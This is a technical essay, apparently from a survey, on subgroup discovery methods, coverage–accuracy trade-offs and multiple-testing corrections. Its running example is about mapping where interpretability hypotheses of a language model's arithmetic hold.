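Beam search can miss conditions that are useful only in combination. Suppose a hypothesis works exactly when both operands are even or both are odd. The condition "the first operand is even" then has a success rate of 50%, the same as the overall rate, so its WRAcc is zero. Adding "the second operand is even" gives a rule with 25% coverage, perfect precision and a WRAcc of 0.125. A beam of 100 would keep all 50 single conditions and so find this pair, but with several hundred conditions it could easily drop both of the conditions needed. Such cases may be uncommon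 in practice. *Robust subgroup discovery* cites a 2021 comparison by Meeng and Knobbe in which beam search was competitive with complete search and considerably faster.

An exhaustive search can guarantee finding the best rule without scoring every rule if it has an optimistic estimate, an upper limit on the score of any specialisation of a rule. Adding a condition can remove cases but never add any, so for WRAcc the best imaginable specialisation keeps every success and removes every failure. With H1 as the target, "B" covers 155 successes. A rule covering exactly those would have a coverage of 0.155 and a rate of 100%, which is 0.5 above the overall rate, so its WRAcc would be 0.0775.

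If the search has already scored "A" at 0.165, it can discard everything below "B" in the lattice. With 50 conditions, that removes 1,225 of the 20,875 rules that have up to three conditions. This is safe because the limit for "B" applies to every rule below it. The limit for "A" is 0.1825, which is higher than 0.165, so the search must still check the rules below "A". To find the best ten rules instead of the best one, the search compares each limit with the tenth-best score so far.

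The reasoning resembles that behind the lower bounds in CORELS, and how much the search can discard depends on how tight the limit is. At a = 0, any rule that covers at least one success might have a specialisation that covers only that success, with the highest possible score. The limit is then 0.5 for almost every rule, so the search can discard almost nothing. Xu and colleagues report that branch-and-bound methods exist for only some quality measures and generally do not scale beyond tens of features.

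### Conditions on numbers

The condition "both operands are below 50" requires someone to choose the threshold of 50. Most subgroup searches instead divide each numeric feature at a few cut points before they start, often so that equal numbers of cases fall between them. With cut points at 10 and 20, the available conditions are "at least 10", "at most 10", "at least 20", "at most 20" and "between 10 and 20". Five cut points give 20 conditions per feature.

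If the cut points for the operands were 25 and 75, no rule could express the region where H1 works, and the search would return an approximation without warning. More cut points reduce this problem but slow the search. In Xu and colleagues' experiments on synthetic data, a conventional search needed about 40 cut points to recover a planted subgroup as accurately as a method that learns the thresholds, and it took about ten times as long. Some searches reduce the problem by choosing new cut points each time they extend a rule, using only the cases the rule still covers.

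Friedman and Fisher's patient rule induction method (PRIM), published in 1999, avoids fixed cut points by trimming the data a little at a time:

1. Start with a box that contains every case.
2. For each numeric feature, consider cutting off a small share of the remaining cases, such as the 5% with the highest values or the 5% with the lowest.
3. Make whichever cut leaves the highest average target in the box.
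4. Repeat until the box reaches a minimum size, then push the edges outwards again wherever that raises the average.

The region where both operands are below 50 is a box. Since H1 does badly on larger operands, PRIM would trim the highest values of one operand or the other until both upper limits were close to 50. Further cuts would do little to raise H1's success rate, because it is about the same throughout the box.

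The method is "patient" because each cut removes only a little of the data. Halving 1,000 prompts at every step leaves about one prompt after ten steps. Cutting 5% at a time still leaves about 400 after 18 steps, so later cuts can make up for a poor early one. The user can also choose between larger and purer regions from the successive boxes. But PRIM scores a box only by the target's average, so it would miss a region in which only the target's spread is unusual.

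### When the unusual thing is a relationship

Sometimes a region is unusual because of how two quantities relate to each other, even though each has an ordinary average. Leman, Feelders and Knobbe introduced exceptional model mining in 2008 to find such regions. The search fits a statistical model to the cases in each candidate subgroup and the same kind of model to all the data. The subgroup's score depends on how far the two models' parameters differ.

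Suppose a researcher raises or lowers one of a network's internal values by various amounts and records how much the answer changes. For each unit added, the answer rises by one in half of the prompts and falls by one in the other half. If the changes to the internal value average zero in each half, so do the changes in the answer, and a search based on averages finds nothing. A line fitted to all the data has a slope of zero, which wrongly suggests that the internal value has no effect. Exceptional model mining would find the two halves because their slopes are +1 and −1.

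The added flexibility means the search takes more computation, because every candidate needs its own fitted model. Xu and colleagues note that this restricts the method to simple models in practice. Optimistic estimates are also harder to derive for a fitted parameter than for a rate, and *Robust subgroup discovery* describes heuristic search as the usual choice for complicated targets. *SubROC* applies exceptional model mining to classifier performance, to find groups on which a classifier does unusually well or badly.

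### Many descriptions of the same region

A search for the ten best rules often returns ten versions of the same rule. In the earlier example, condition C, "the sum is below 100", covers every prompt in A and ten others. With H1 as the target, "A" has a WRAcc of 0.165, "A and C" also has 0.165 because it covers the same prompts, and "C" has 0.162. The top three results therefore describe nearly the same region. A reader might mistake them for three separate findings, and they could push a different region off the list.

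CN2-SD, which Lavrač and colleagues published in 2004, adapts the CN2 rule learner to subgroup discovery. One way it reduces repetition is to lower the weight of cases already covered by a rule instead of removing them. In one version, a case counts as one half after one rule has covered it and as one third after two. A near-copy of an earlier rule therefore scores lower, so a rule for another region can outrank it. Because covered cases stay in the data, an input can belong to several subgroups with different rates, as with CN2's unordered rules.

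*Robust subgroup discovery* instead puts the subgroups in order. A subgroup list works like a decision list, except that its default rule always uses the overall rate, whereas a predictive list fits its default to the leftover cases. The list therefore includes a subgroup only if the rate among its cases differs from the overall rate.

The paper judges lists by the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which RIPPER also uses. Finding the best list is NP-hard, so the paper's algorithm, SSD++, builds one by sequential covering. Each time, it uses beam search to find the subgroup that shortens the encoding most, and it stops when no subgroup shortens it. The saving, or gain, is approximately

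cases covered × KL divergence − cost of encoding an unknown rate − cost of describing the rule.

The first term is the number of bits saved by encoding the covered cases with their own rate instead of the overall one. H1 is right on half of all prompts, so each result takes one bit at the overall rate. Within A, where H1 is right 91% of the time, a result takes only 0.43 bits on average. That saves 0.57 bits on each of 400 prompts, or 229 bits. With 50 yes-or-no conditions to choose from, the two penalties total about 14 bits, which leaves a gain of about 214. For "A and B", the saving is 71 bits and the penalties total about 20, so the gain is 51.

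SSD++ can also divide the gain by the number of cases covered, which favours smaller and more extreme subgroups. Before we subtract the bits needed to describe each rule, "A and B" saves more per prompt than "A", at 0.71 bits against 0.57. After we subtract them, "A" is slightly ahead, at 0.54 against 0.51, because "A and B" has an extra condition to describe and fewer prompts to spread those bits over. "A" comes first whether or not we divide the gain, and the finished list is as follows.

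| Rule, in order | Prompts covered | H1 correct | Rate the list gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| If A | 400 | 365 | 91% |
| Else if not B | 450 | 75 | 17% |
| Default | 150 | 60 | 50% (overall) |

The predictive list for the same data was "if A then yes, else no". The subgroup list also has an entry for prompts where neither condition holds, on which H1 does exceptionally badly. It has no separate entry for the last 150 prompts. H1 is right on 40% of those, but an entry for them would save only about four bits and take about 13 to encode.

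*Robust subgroup discovery* compares SSD++ with other methods on 54 datasets, scoring each list by the sum of its subgroups' KL divergences, weighted by subgroup size. For categorical targets, SSD++ had the best score on 14 of 29 datasets, and ordinary sequential covering had the best on 13. For numeric targets, SSD++ had the best score on 23 of 25. Much of its lead on numeric targets comes from the choice of score, which takes account of spread, as SSD++ does, while the other methods in this comparison used only averages. The SSD++ lists were sometimes long. On one dataset of chess endgames, SSD++ returned 351 subgroups and sequential covering returned 43.

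The stronger evidence for the MDL approach comes from a test that held out half of each dataset. In 77% of comparisons, SSD++ described the held-out half better than versions of itself without the two penalties, and it always found fewer subgroups. The penalties partly correct for having tried many rules.

The user's choice of trade-off between subgroup size and difference can matter more than the choice of algorithm. SSD++ produced two very different lists from the exam results of 12,412 engineering students in Colombia. Using the total gain, it found seven subgroups covering 84% of the students. The first contained 1,676 students from better-off families who had gone to private schools, and they averaged 88% in English, compared with 68% overall. Using the gain per student, it found 34 subgroups, and the first contained only 39 students, who averaged 92%. Both lists link family circumstances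 to grades, but the first would be more useful for planning a policy and the second for finding extreme cases.

### Searching by gradient

Beam search and exhaustive search both try out separate rules one after another. Xu and colleagues' method, Syflow, adjusts a single rule gradually, in the way that a neural network learns. An ordinary threshold makes this difficult, because a small shift in it usually changes nothing until some case suddenly moves in or out of the subgroup. Syflow therefore starts with soft conditions, which give each case a degree of membership between 0 and 1. For a feature x with a lower bound α and an upper bound β, the degree simplifies to

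1 / (1 + e^((α−x)/t) + e^((x−β)/t)).

The temperature t controls how blurred the bounds are. With bounds of 0 and 50 and t = 5, an operand of 45 has a membership of 0.73 and an operand of 55 has 0.27. With t = 1, the memberships are 0.99 and 0.01. Syflow lowers the temperature during training, so the soft condition becomes an ordinary one that a person can read.

Syflow joins conditions with "and" by taking a weighted harmonic mean of their values. If two equally weighted conditions have values of 1 and 0.01, the mean is about 0.02, so failing one condition is enough to exclude a case. Multiplying the values would have a similar effect, but with many features the gradients would become too small to learn from. Syflow also learns the weights, and a condition whose weight falls to zero drops out of the rule.

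Training then alternates between two steps. In the first step, Syflow fits one model to the target's distribution in the whole data and another to its distribution in the current subgroup. These models are normalising flows, which are neural networks that reshape a simple bell curve to match the data, so the target doesn't have to follow a standard distribution. In the second step, Syflow adjusts the bounds and weights to increase a score, which is the KL divergence between the two distributions multiplied by a power of the subgroup's size. When it looks for further subgroups, it adds a reward to the score for differing from those already found.

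In a test on gold clusters, where the target was an electronic property related to conductivity, Syflow found physically plausible subgroups, such as clusters with an odd number of atoms greater than eight. Its advantages are greatest for data like this, with numeric features and an irregular target. They would matter less in the arithmetic example, where the target is only "right" or "wrong", although Syflow could learn the threshold of 50 directly from the operands. Gradient search also doesn't guarantee finding the best rule, whereas exhaustive search does when it is feasible.

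*Discovering Subgroups with Exceptional Survival Characteristics* (Al Rahwanji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) later adapted Syflow's soft rules to data on the time until an event, such as a relapse or finding a job. Some cases are incomplete, for example when a patient leaves the study before relapsing. The paper's method, SySurv, estimates a curve for each person showing the chance that the event has not yet happened, and searches for groups whose members' curves lie far from the population's. In unemployment data, it found that people over 58 with unemployment insurance took exceptionally long to find work again.

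How far SySurv outperforms other methods depends on the measure. *Learning Actionable Insights from scientific data* (Vreeken, 2025) presents early results for five methods on 13 datasets. On the measure SySurv optimises, its average rank was 1.54, and the next best method's was 2.46. On the logrank statistic, a standard measure in survival analysis, SySurv was almost level with an older rule learner, at 2.38 against 2.42.

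SySurv also shows that a learned rule can contain more conditions than it needs. When features are correlated, several combinations of conditions may pick out nearly the same people. By default, Al Rahwanji and colleagues keep all these conditions so that the user can decide which are informative. They also offer a pruning step that repeatedly drops the condition whose removal changes the subgroup's membership least. Neither option can establish which of the correlated features is responsible for the difference.

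*Differential Subgroup Discovery* (2026) uses the same kind of soft rule to compare two populations. Its method, DiffSub, looks for a region where the target is distributed differently in one population than in the other, even if neither distribution is unusual compared with the data as a whole. DiffSub finds one region at a time. The simplest way to find more is to exclude the cases in that region and run it again, as in sequential covering.

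## How is coverage traded against accuracy?

WRAcc, the penalised error in CORELS and the other scores described so far fix in advance how much accuracy to give up for a larger region. A researcher can instead find the best accuracy available at each level of coverage and choose afterwards. These best combinations form the coverage–accuracy frontier. A list of rules is on the frontier if no other list has higher coverage without lower precision, or higher precision without lower coverage.

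In the arithmetic example, a rule can assign the prompts it covers to H1 or H2, and any other prompts are left unexplained. Rule lists built from the conditions A (both operands are below 50) and B (an operand ends in 5) give five points on the frontier.

| List | Coverage | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| If A and B, H1 | 10% | 95 of 100 | 95% |
| If A and B, H1; else if B, H2 | 25% | 230 of 250 | 92% |
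| If A, H1 | 40% | 365 of 400 | 91.25% |
| If A, H1; else if B, H2 | 55% | 500 of 550 | 90.9% |
| If A, H1; else H2 | 100% | 680 of 1,000 | 68% |

Raising coverage from 40% to 55% barely lowers precision, because H2 is right on 90% of the 150 added prompts. The last step adds 450 prompts, but H2 is right on only 40% of them. The overall precision of 68% makes that step look better than it is, because it averages those prompts with the 550 that the list already explained well.

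### Three ways to choose a point

Selective classification is the statistical theory of predictors that may decline to answer. It pairs a predictor with a selection function, which decides whether to accept each case. The error rate among accepted cases is the selective risk, which here equals one minus precision. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a predictor's whole performance by its risk–coverage curve, which is the same trade-off with errors on the vertical axis. There are three common ways to pick a point on it:

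- Set a minimum precision and maximise coverage. A minimum of 90% selects the list with 55% coverage, and a minimum of 91% selects "if A, H1", with 40%.
- Set a minimum coverage and maximise precision. A minimum of 50% selects the list with 55% coverage, but a minimum of 60% forces the researcher to explain everything, at 68% precision.
- Set a price for each uncovered case, as a fraction of the cost of an error. At a price of 0.2, the list with 55% coverage costs 50 errors plus 450 × 0.2, or 140 in total. The 40% list costs 155 and the 100% list costs 320.

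*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that all three lead to the same kind of strategy. The best selection function accepts every case whose expected error is below some threshold and rejects every case above it. It may have to accept a random share of the cases exactly at the threshold. With a minimum precision of 91%, for instance, it would accept all 100 prompts in "A and B" and a random 400 of the 450 prompts on which the better hypothesis is right 90% of the time. That gives 50% coverage instead of 40%.

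Randomisation doesn't make sense for a map of explanations, because whether a hypothesis applied to a prompt would depend on chance. Without it, the three methods can select different lists. Any penalty on uncovered prompts between 0.10 and 0.60 selects the list with 55% coverage, and any penalty between 0.05 and 0.10 selects the list with 10%. The lists with 25% and 40% coverage are best only at a penalty of exactly 0.10, where they tie with the other two. A researcher who wants 40% coverage therefore has to set one of the minimums instead.

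The methods also respond differently when the mix of prompts changes. If the number of prompts satisfying neither A nor B doubles to 900, a penalty of 0.2 per unexplained prompt still leaves all of them unexplained, because the decision depends only on how often H2 fails on them. A minimum coverage of 50% now requires 725 explained prompts, so at least 175 of the badly explained ones must be included. A penalty is therefore more stable for deciding where a hypothesis holds, although Franc and colleagues point out that it can be hard to set when the losses from errors and abstentions are measured in different units.

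All these figures describe a sample. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* gives a method that keeps the selective risk on new cases below a chosen limit, at a chosen confidence level, while covering as much as possible. In the example, if the researcher had fixed both rules before collecting the data, an exact binomial calculation would give 95% confidence that H1's precision is above about 90% on "A and B" and above about 89% on "A". The smaller region leads by almost four points in the sample but by only about one point when these lower bounds are compared, because it contains only 100 prompts. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) notes that the classic guarantees cover a single target specified in advance, so they don't protect someone who inspects the whole curve and then picks the most attractive point.

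### Rules first, black box for the rest

Hybrid models use rules for the cases the rules cover and a black-box model, such as a neural network or a large collection of decision trees, for the rest. Researchers in this area call the rules' coverage "transparency". They measure accuracy over all cases, including those the black box handles, to see how many cases the rules can take over before the whole system becomes less accurate.

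Wang (2018), in *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute*, uses one set of rules for "yes" and another for "no". The method, HyRS, searches for the rules that minimise

error rate + θ₁ × number of rules − θ₂ × coverage.

Rewarding coverage at a rate of θ₂ is equivalent to penalising each uncovered case at the same rate. With a random forest as the black box, the rules could replace the forest in 82% of cases in data on juvenile delinquency, 91% in data on credit card defaults and 82% in data on reoffending, without lowering accuracy on test data. For hospital readmissions of diabetes patients, they could replace it in only 10% of cases. None of these models needed more than five rules.

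Extending coverage further can sharply reduce accuracy. On the delinquency data, accuracy stayed almost flat up to about 70% coverage and then fell quickly. In another test, a neural network predicted with 96% accuracy whether medical crowdfunding appeals would fail. When seven rules handled about 82% of the appeals instead, the system's accuracy fell to 77%. However, Wang had limited the rules to facts known when an appeal was launched, while the network also used a week of later activity.

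Pan, Wang and Hara (2020), in *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models*, let the user choose the coverage. Their companion rule list runs from more accurate rules to less accurate ones, and a user can stop after any rule and leave the remaining cases to the black box. Each stopping point has a coverage and an overall accuracy, so one list gives a curve of accuracy against coverage. Training maximises the area under this curve minus a penalty for each rule.

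The area under the curve is larger when a list puts its reliable rules first. In the arithmetic example, the language model itself can serve as the black box. It makes no errors on the prompts left to it, since it reproduces its own behaviour, but those prompts are left unexplained. The list "if A, H1; else if B, H2; else H2" has an overall accuracy of 96.5% after the first rule, 95% after the second and 68% at the end, and the area under its curve is 0.90. The list "if not A, H2; else H1" makes the same predictions at full coverage, but its area is only 0.79, because it begins with the region where its predictions are least accurate.

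With a random forest as the black box, companion lists had a larger area than two kinds of separately trained rule list on seven of eight datasets. The lead over the better of the two was small, at 0.004 to 0.011. Pan and colleagues also asked 154 survey participants to choose between a rule and a black box with stated accuracies. About 80% would accept a relative loss of accuracy of up to 4% to get a rule, but roughly another fifth of participants would not accept a 5% loss. At least 30% still preferred the rule when it was 25% less accurate, so no single trade-off would suit all of these users.

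Both methods rely on random local search, which makes coverage hard to control. Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, reran them with different random seeds. On census income data, HyRS's coverage jumped from 0 to 50% at a certain coverage weight. Coverage can jump like this even with a perfect search, as it does from 10% to 55% in the arithmetic example at a weight of 0.10. On reoffending data, a user of companion lists who wanted at least 50% coverage would have had to accept about 75% in half the runs.

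Ferry and colleagues' method, HybridCORELS, adapts the exact search of CORELS. Among the rule lists that meet a required minimum coverage of the training data, it finds the one with the lowest error plus a penalty for each rule. A very small penalty on uncovered cases serves only to break ties. Coverage on test data was very close to coverage in training. On two of three datasets, rules could handle about 70% of cases with no loss of accuracy. On the third, three rules covering 43% of cases made the system slightly more accurate than the black box alone, perhaps because simple rules are less prone to overfitting.

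One version of HybridCORELS learns the rules first and then trains the black box to concentrate on the remaining cases. The other starts from a finished black box, as does a researcher studying an existing network. However, a hybrid's rules replace the black box, so they can reach the right answer in a different way, while a mechanistic hypothesis has to match how the network reaches it.

### Frontiers for subgroups

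Yang and colleagues also trace a frontier, using KL divergence instead of precision, by searching for the most unusual subgroup at every minimum size. They assume that the inputs divide into "atoms" and that the target's distribution is constant within each atom. They prove that, at every minimum size, at least one best region consists of whole atoms plus at most part of one more.

To see why, suppose a region contains parts of two atoms. Replacing some cases from one with the same number from the other keeps the region's size unchanged. KL divergence is convex (its graph curves upwards), so it is highest at one end of this line of exchanges, where one of the two atoms is entirely inside or entirely outside the region. Repeating the exchange leaves at most one partial atom.

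If the four rows of the arithmetic table are atoms and the target is H1's success, the best region covering at least 20% of prompts consists of "A and B" plus any 100 of the 300 prompts that satisfy only A. H1 is right on 92.5% of the prompts in this region. But nothing relevant to H1 separates those 100 prompts from the other 200, so no meaningful rule can describe the region. Including part of an atom serves the same purpose as the coin toss in selective classification. A researcher who wants a readable rule would extend the region to all of A.

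Even choosing the best set of whole atoms is NP-hard. Yang and colleagues therefore use a tree learner to estimate the atoms and a greedy search to select them. The search adds or removes one atom at a time and tries trimming a single atom, until no change helps. The result is often a union of several rules, which takes longer to describe than a single rule.

Yang and colleagues' method found the most unusual region in 78 of 95 comparisons on held-out data, across 19 datasets and five minimum region sizes from 50 to 300 training cases. Part of that lead comes from the set-up, because the rival methods ran with default settings, which suit a single trade-off, and scored zero when they returned no region large enough. When the search had no minimum size, a simpler version of Yang and colleagues' method that just picks the most unusual atom was best on 10 of the 19 datasets.

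Yang and colleagues did not compare the greedy search with an exact search, so it is unknown how far it falls short of the true optimum. They also report no running times. One of their results suggests the shortfall can be large. On the Elevators dataset, the greedy search with a minimum of 50 cases found a region with a held-out divergence of 0.32, while the simpler version, also limited to atoms with at least 50 cases, found a single atom with a divergence of 1.51. The greedy search could have returned that atom, so it either got stuck at a local optimum or fitted noise.

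In *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects*, Chiu (2025) looks for the subgroups that benefit most from a treatment. Chiu scores each subgroup by coverage^α multiplied by a rescaled treatment effect. Each value of α gives one set of rules, and varying α traces a frontier of subgroup size against effect size.

Chiu multiplies the two quantities because a weighted sum of them can miss points on the frontier. A weighted sum has straight contour lines, which can touch the frontier only where it bulges outwards. A product has curved contours, which can also touch the frontier in some places where it curves inwards. In a simulation with three planted rules, both scores recovered the entire frontier when it bulged outwards. When it curved inwards, the weighted sum recovered none of the points between the two ends, while the product recovered some of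 them.

Chiu also gives a reason to choose one point over another. In data on 7,830 applicants to Job Corps, an American training programme for young people, the smallest subgroups had at most double the average effect on earnings, and were so small that a follow-up test would probably have missed that effect. The subgroups most likely to pass such a test contained over 80% of applicants and still had above-average effects. Someone mapping hypotheses could likewise choose the region whose success new interventions are most likely to confirm.

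### What a good point on the frontier can hide

A region with high average precision can contain a part where the explanation fails. Suppose the researcher in the arithmetic example requires 80% precision overall. The list with 55% coverage exceeds that, so a search for more coverage can add a rule with any condition that matches 150 of the 450 badly explained prompts. If H2 is right on 60 of them, the list now covers 70% of prompts at exactly 80% precision, even though the new rule is wrong on 90 of its 150 prompts.

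A rule list that Pan and colleagues built for the delinquency data shows the same effect. Its first rule covers 84% of cases and is as accurate as the black box, at 93%. The fourth rule covers under 3% and is right 52% of the time, compared with 71% for the black box. Using all four rules instead of only the first lowers overall accuracy by just over one percentage point, so readers can't tell from the overall figure how poor the last rule is.

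Setting a minimum precision for each rule, instead of for the whole list, would exclude both of these bad rules. It doesn't help when the weak part lies inside a single rule's region. Yang and colleagues prove that if one part of a region has a different target distribution from the rest, at least one of the two parts is more unusual than the whole. The most unusual region is therefore uniform inside when regions can be any size. A minimum size removes this guarantee, because the search may have to add weaker cases to reach it. A researcher can check for weak parts by running a second subgroup search inside each accepted region, with the hypothesis's failures as the target.

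High coverage can also come from an explanation with very little content. For example, the uninformative hypothesis in Pîslar and colleagues' experiment is that the network holds the full sum somewhere before it answers. It would score 100% on both coverage and precision, ahead of every list in the table. A frontier of coverage against precision is informative only when its hypotheses are comparably specific, which is why Pîslar and colleagues weigh a hypothesis's strength against its faithfulness.

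Easy tests can inflate precision in a similar way. If the two prompts in an interchange intervention have the same value of X+Y, the hypothesis predicts that the answer will stay the same, and a location that plays no part in computing the sum would also pass. A region with many such swaps will look well explained under almost any hypothesis. Researchers comparing regions should therefore count only the swaps for which the hypothesis predicts a changed answer, or at least report those swaps separately.

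## Why do discovered subgroups fail on new data, and which checks catch this?

The precision figures along a coverage–accuracy frontier usually come from the same inputs that the search used to choose its rules, so they tend to be too high. A rule may overfit by including conditions that fit noise in those inputs. There is also a multiple testing problem, since a search that tries thousands of rules will find some that score well by luck. Overfitted and lucky rules do worse on new inputs. A rule can also do just as well on new inputs and still mislead, because its condition is only correlated with the property that causes the model's behaviour, and more data of the same kind can't expose this.

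### Rules that cover few cases

*Concept Learning and the Problem of Small Disjuncts* (Holte, Acker and Porter, 1989) first described how badly rules can do when they cover few training cases. (A disjunct is one of several rules that lead to the same label.) *Small Disjuncts*, a summary of later research, reports that tests on many datasets have confirmed that these small disjuncts have much higher error rates than other rules. In its example, the tree learner C4.5 predicted politicians' parties from congressional voting records. The smallest disjuncts that together covered 20% of the correctly classified test cases also covered more than 90% of the errors.

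A rule that covers only a few prompts can easily look accurate by chance. Hypothesis H1 in the arithmetic example is right on half of all prompts. If a rule's condition is unrelated to whether H1 is right, a rule covering five prompts still has a 1 in 32 chance of looking perfect. For a rule covering 100 prompts, the chance of even 75 successes is less than one in three million. Chiu found that overfitting is a particular concern in searches for small groups with large effects, because a combination of conditions may matter only in the training data.

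Some small rules describe real exceptions, so collecting more cases from their regions is better than deleting them all. A model might, for example, have a separate way of adding round numbers and use it on only 2% of prompts. Collecting more cases is hard in a clinical trial, but a researcher studying a language model can write several hundred more prompts with round numbers and repeat the interventions.

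### Why more search can make rules worse

A wider search finds rules that score at least as well on the training data, but those rules can be less accurate on new cases. Quinlan and Cameron-Jones (1995) found this on many real-world problems in *Oversearching and Layered Search in Empirical Learning*. They proposed a layered search that starts greedily and widens in each round until it meets a stopping criterion. It often produced more accurate rules than either a greedy search or a moderately wide beam search.

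Jensen and Cohen (2000) trace both this oversearching and overfitting to a single step in *Multiple Comparisons in Induction Algorithms*, where the learner scores many candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose a search compares 1,000 unrelated rules that each cover 20 prompts, and H1 is actually right half the time under each rule. The best rule will typically show 17 successes out of 20, or 85%. If each rule covered 200 prompts, the best would show only about 61%. The highest score exceeds the true rate by more when there are more candidates or when each one covers fewer cases.

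Each rule's observed precision is a fair estimate on its own, and becomes too optimistic only because the search picked the highest. *Why Is Rule Learning Optimistic and How to Correct It* makes this point and shows that a common remedy, the m-estimate, only partly works. The m-estimate scores a rule as

(successes + m × overall rate) / (cases covered + m).

With two equally common labels and m = 2, this is the Laplace correction in CN2. It reduces the lucky rule's 85% to 82%, and m = 10 reduces it to 73%, but the true figure is 50%. The formula accounts for how many cases the rule covers but not for how many rules the search compared.

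The same mechanism affects the choice of features. An operand with 40 possible cut points offers 80 one-sided conditions, while "an operand ends in 5" offers only two, counting its negation, so the operand has many more chances to score well by luck. Jensen and Cohen call the resulting mistakes attribute selection errors. Jensen (1997) had earlier found, in *Adjusting for Multiple Testing in Decision Tree Pruning*, that pruning trees with a correction for multiple tests led to better models, which is evidence that the number of comparisons matters in practice.

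However, oversearching isn't inevitable. Quinlan and Cameron-Jones had tested only one scoring formula. Janssen and Fürnkranz (2008) compared several and found that wider search improved results for some, including plain precision, and harmed them for more complex ones. They recommend using one score to decide which rules to extend and another to judge the finished rules. The exact search in CORELS may have avoided losing accuracy because it chooses among a limited set of candidate rules and penalizes each one it uses.

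### The best of 161,800 rules

The earlier count of 20,875 rules from 50 conditions left out negations such as "not A". With negations, each condition gives two rules, each pair gives four and each set of three gives eight. That makes 161,800 rules of up to three conditions (100 + 4,900 + 156,800).

If none of these rules is related to H1's success and the researcher tests each one at the usual 5% level, about 8,090 will pass on average. Many of the rules overlap, so the number in any one dataset could be far higher or lower, but a researcher who reports the best ten will almost certainly have ten rules that look impressive.

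A well-known warning about multiple testing comes from ISIS-2, a trial published in 1988 in which about 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks received aspirin or a placebo. Aspirin clearly worked, with 9.4% of patients on it dying of vascular causes over five weeks, compared with 11.8% on placebo. The investigators then divided the patients by star sign.

| Star sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths with placebo |
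|---|---|---|
| Gemini or Libra | 150 of 1,357 (11.1%) | 147 of 1,442 (10.2%) |
| All others | 654 of 7,228 (9.0%) | 869 of 7,157 (12.1%) |

In one very large trial, aspirin appeared slightly harmful to people born under Gemini or Libra and especially good for everyone else. The investigators included this absurd result to show how unreliable subgroup findings can be, even in a trial of that size.

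The difference between the two rows would look convincing if someone had predicted it. A standard test gives a p-value of 0.0018, meaning that if star sign made no difference, chance would produce a difference this large only about twice in 1,000 trials. But 12 signs form 66 pairs, and any of them could have stood out by chance. Multiplying the p-value by 66 gives 0.12, which is above the usual limit of 0.05. The best guess is therefore that aspirin works as well for Librans as for anyone else.

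### Correcting for the number of rules tried

The calculation for the star signs is a Bonferroni correction. To keep the chance of even one false finding below 5%, the researcher divides 0.05 by the number of rules the search could have chosen. With 161,800 rules, a rule counts as a finding only if its p-value is below about 0.0000003.

The Bonferroni correction mostly removes weak effects and small regions. For a rule fixed in advance that covers 100 prompts, 59 successes are enough to show at the 5% level that H1 does better there than its overall rate of 50%. The correction raises this requirement to 75. The rules "A" (both operands below 50), with 365 successes out of 400, and "A and B", with 95 out of 100, pass easily. Cutting the number of candidates to a tenth would only lower the requirement from 75 to 73.

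The researcher must count every rule the search could have reached, including those a beam search skipped, because which rules it skipped depended on the data. Other choices add to the count. Someone who tries ten hypotheses at each of 30 layers and searches for regions each time must correct for 48.5 million combinations, which raises the threshold to 80 successes out of 100.

Bonferroni's method is stricter than necessary when many rules cover too few cases to pass. At the corrected level for 161,800 rules, even 21 successes out of 21 would not be significant. A rule covering 21 prompts therefore can't produce a false finding and doesn't need to be counted, as Tarone observed in 1990. Leaving out such rules makes the threshold less strict, but some of them may then be able to pass and need to be counted again. Tarone's method therefore uses a threshold that is consistent with the number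 of rules that could pass it. Rules are left out based on their coverage, not their number of successes, so this adds no bias.

LAMP, which Terada and colleagues published in 2013, makes Tarone's idea practical for large searches. Adding a condition never increases a rule's coverage, so once a rule covers too few cases, LAMP can discard every longer version of it. The gain depends on the data. If each of the 50 conditions holds for a random 10% of the 1,000 prompts, about half of the 161,800 rules cover too few prompts, and the significance threshold roughly doubles. If each condition holds for half of the prompts, a typical rule with three conditions covers about 125, so LAMP can discard few rules. LAMP helps most when rules can have any number of conditions. In breast cancer data, it found significant combinations of up to eight binding motifs (short DNA patterns that regulatory proteins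 attach to).

Bonferroni and Tarone both treat near-identical rules as separate chances to be lucky. Condition C, "the sum is below 100", covers every prompt in A and only ten others, so if one of these rules is lucky, the other probably is too. Westfall and Young's permutation method, from 1993, takes account of such overlaps:

1. Shuffle the results, so that each prompt gets the "H1 correct" or "H1 wrong" of a random other prompt. This breaks any link between the conditions and H1's success.
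2. Run the whole search again on the shuffled data, and record the smallest p-value of any rule.
3. Repeat this, say, 1,000 times.
4. Accept a rule from the real data only if its p-value is below the smallest one in at least 95% of the shuffled runs.

The searches on shuffled data show how well the best rule tends to score by chance, given how the actual rules overlap. They require 1,000 further searches, although later algorithms avoid much of the repetition. The method also assumes that any prompt could equally well have had any other prompt's result. If the data contain five rewordings of each sum, the researcher should shuffle whole groups of five, because the results within each group are probably correlated.

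Duivesteijn and Knobbe (2011) use shuffled data in a similar way, but compare the quality measure itself instead of p-values. This works with any score, including those with no standard test, such as the difference between two fitted models in exceptional model mining. MechaRule, a method that relates rules about a model's behaviour to its internals, also uses shuffled labels as a control.

Comparing raw scores can put small regions at a disadvantage, because WRAcc on shuffled data varies most for rules that cover about half of the prompts. With 1,000 prompts and 161,800 rules, the best score on shuffled data would exceed roughly 0.04 in no more than about 5% of runs. "A" scores 0.165, far above this, but "A and B" scores 0.045 and only just passes, even though 95 out of 100 is extremely unlikely to be luck. A p-value accounts for the rule's size, so both rules would pass comfortably under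 Westfall and Young's method.

None of these corrections removes needless conditions. If A is one of the 50 conditions, 4,803 of the 161,800 rules include it. If the other conditions make no difference among prompts that satisfy A, H1 has a true success rate of about 91% under all 4,803 rules, compared with 50% overall. A valid test could accept thousands of these rules, even though they all describe parts of the same region.

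### Penalties for complicated rules

The minimum description length (MDL) principle corrects for multiple testing without p-values. Describing one of 161,800 equally likely rules takes about 17.3 bits, so a rule must shorten the encoding of the results by more than that to be worth adding. SSD++, the method in *Robust subgroup discovery*, uses fewer bits to describe short rules than long ones. In the paper's example, a rule about car prices with two conditions, "the car is heavy" and "it travels at most 8 km per litre in the city", takes 16 bits to describe. About seven of those bits specify which two of the 17 variables the rule uses.

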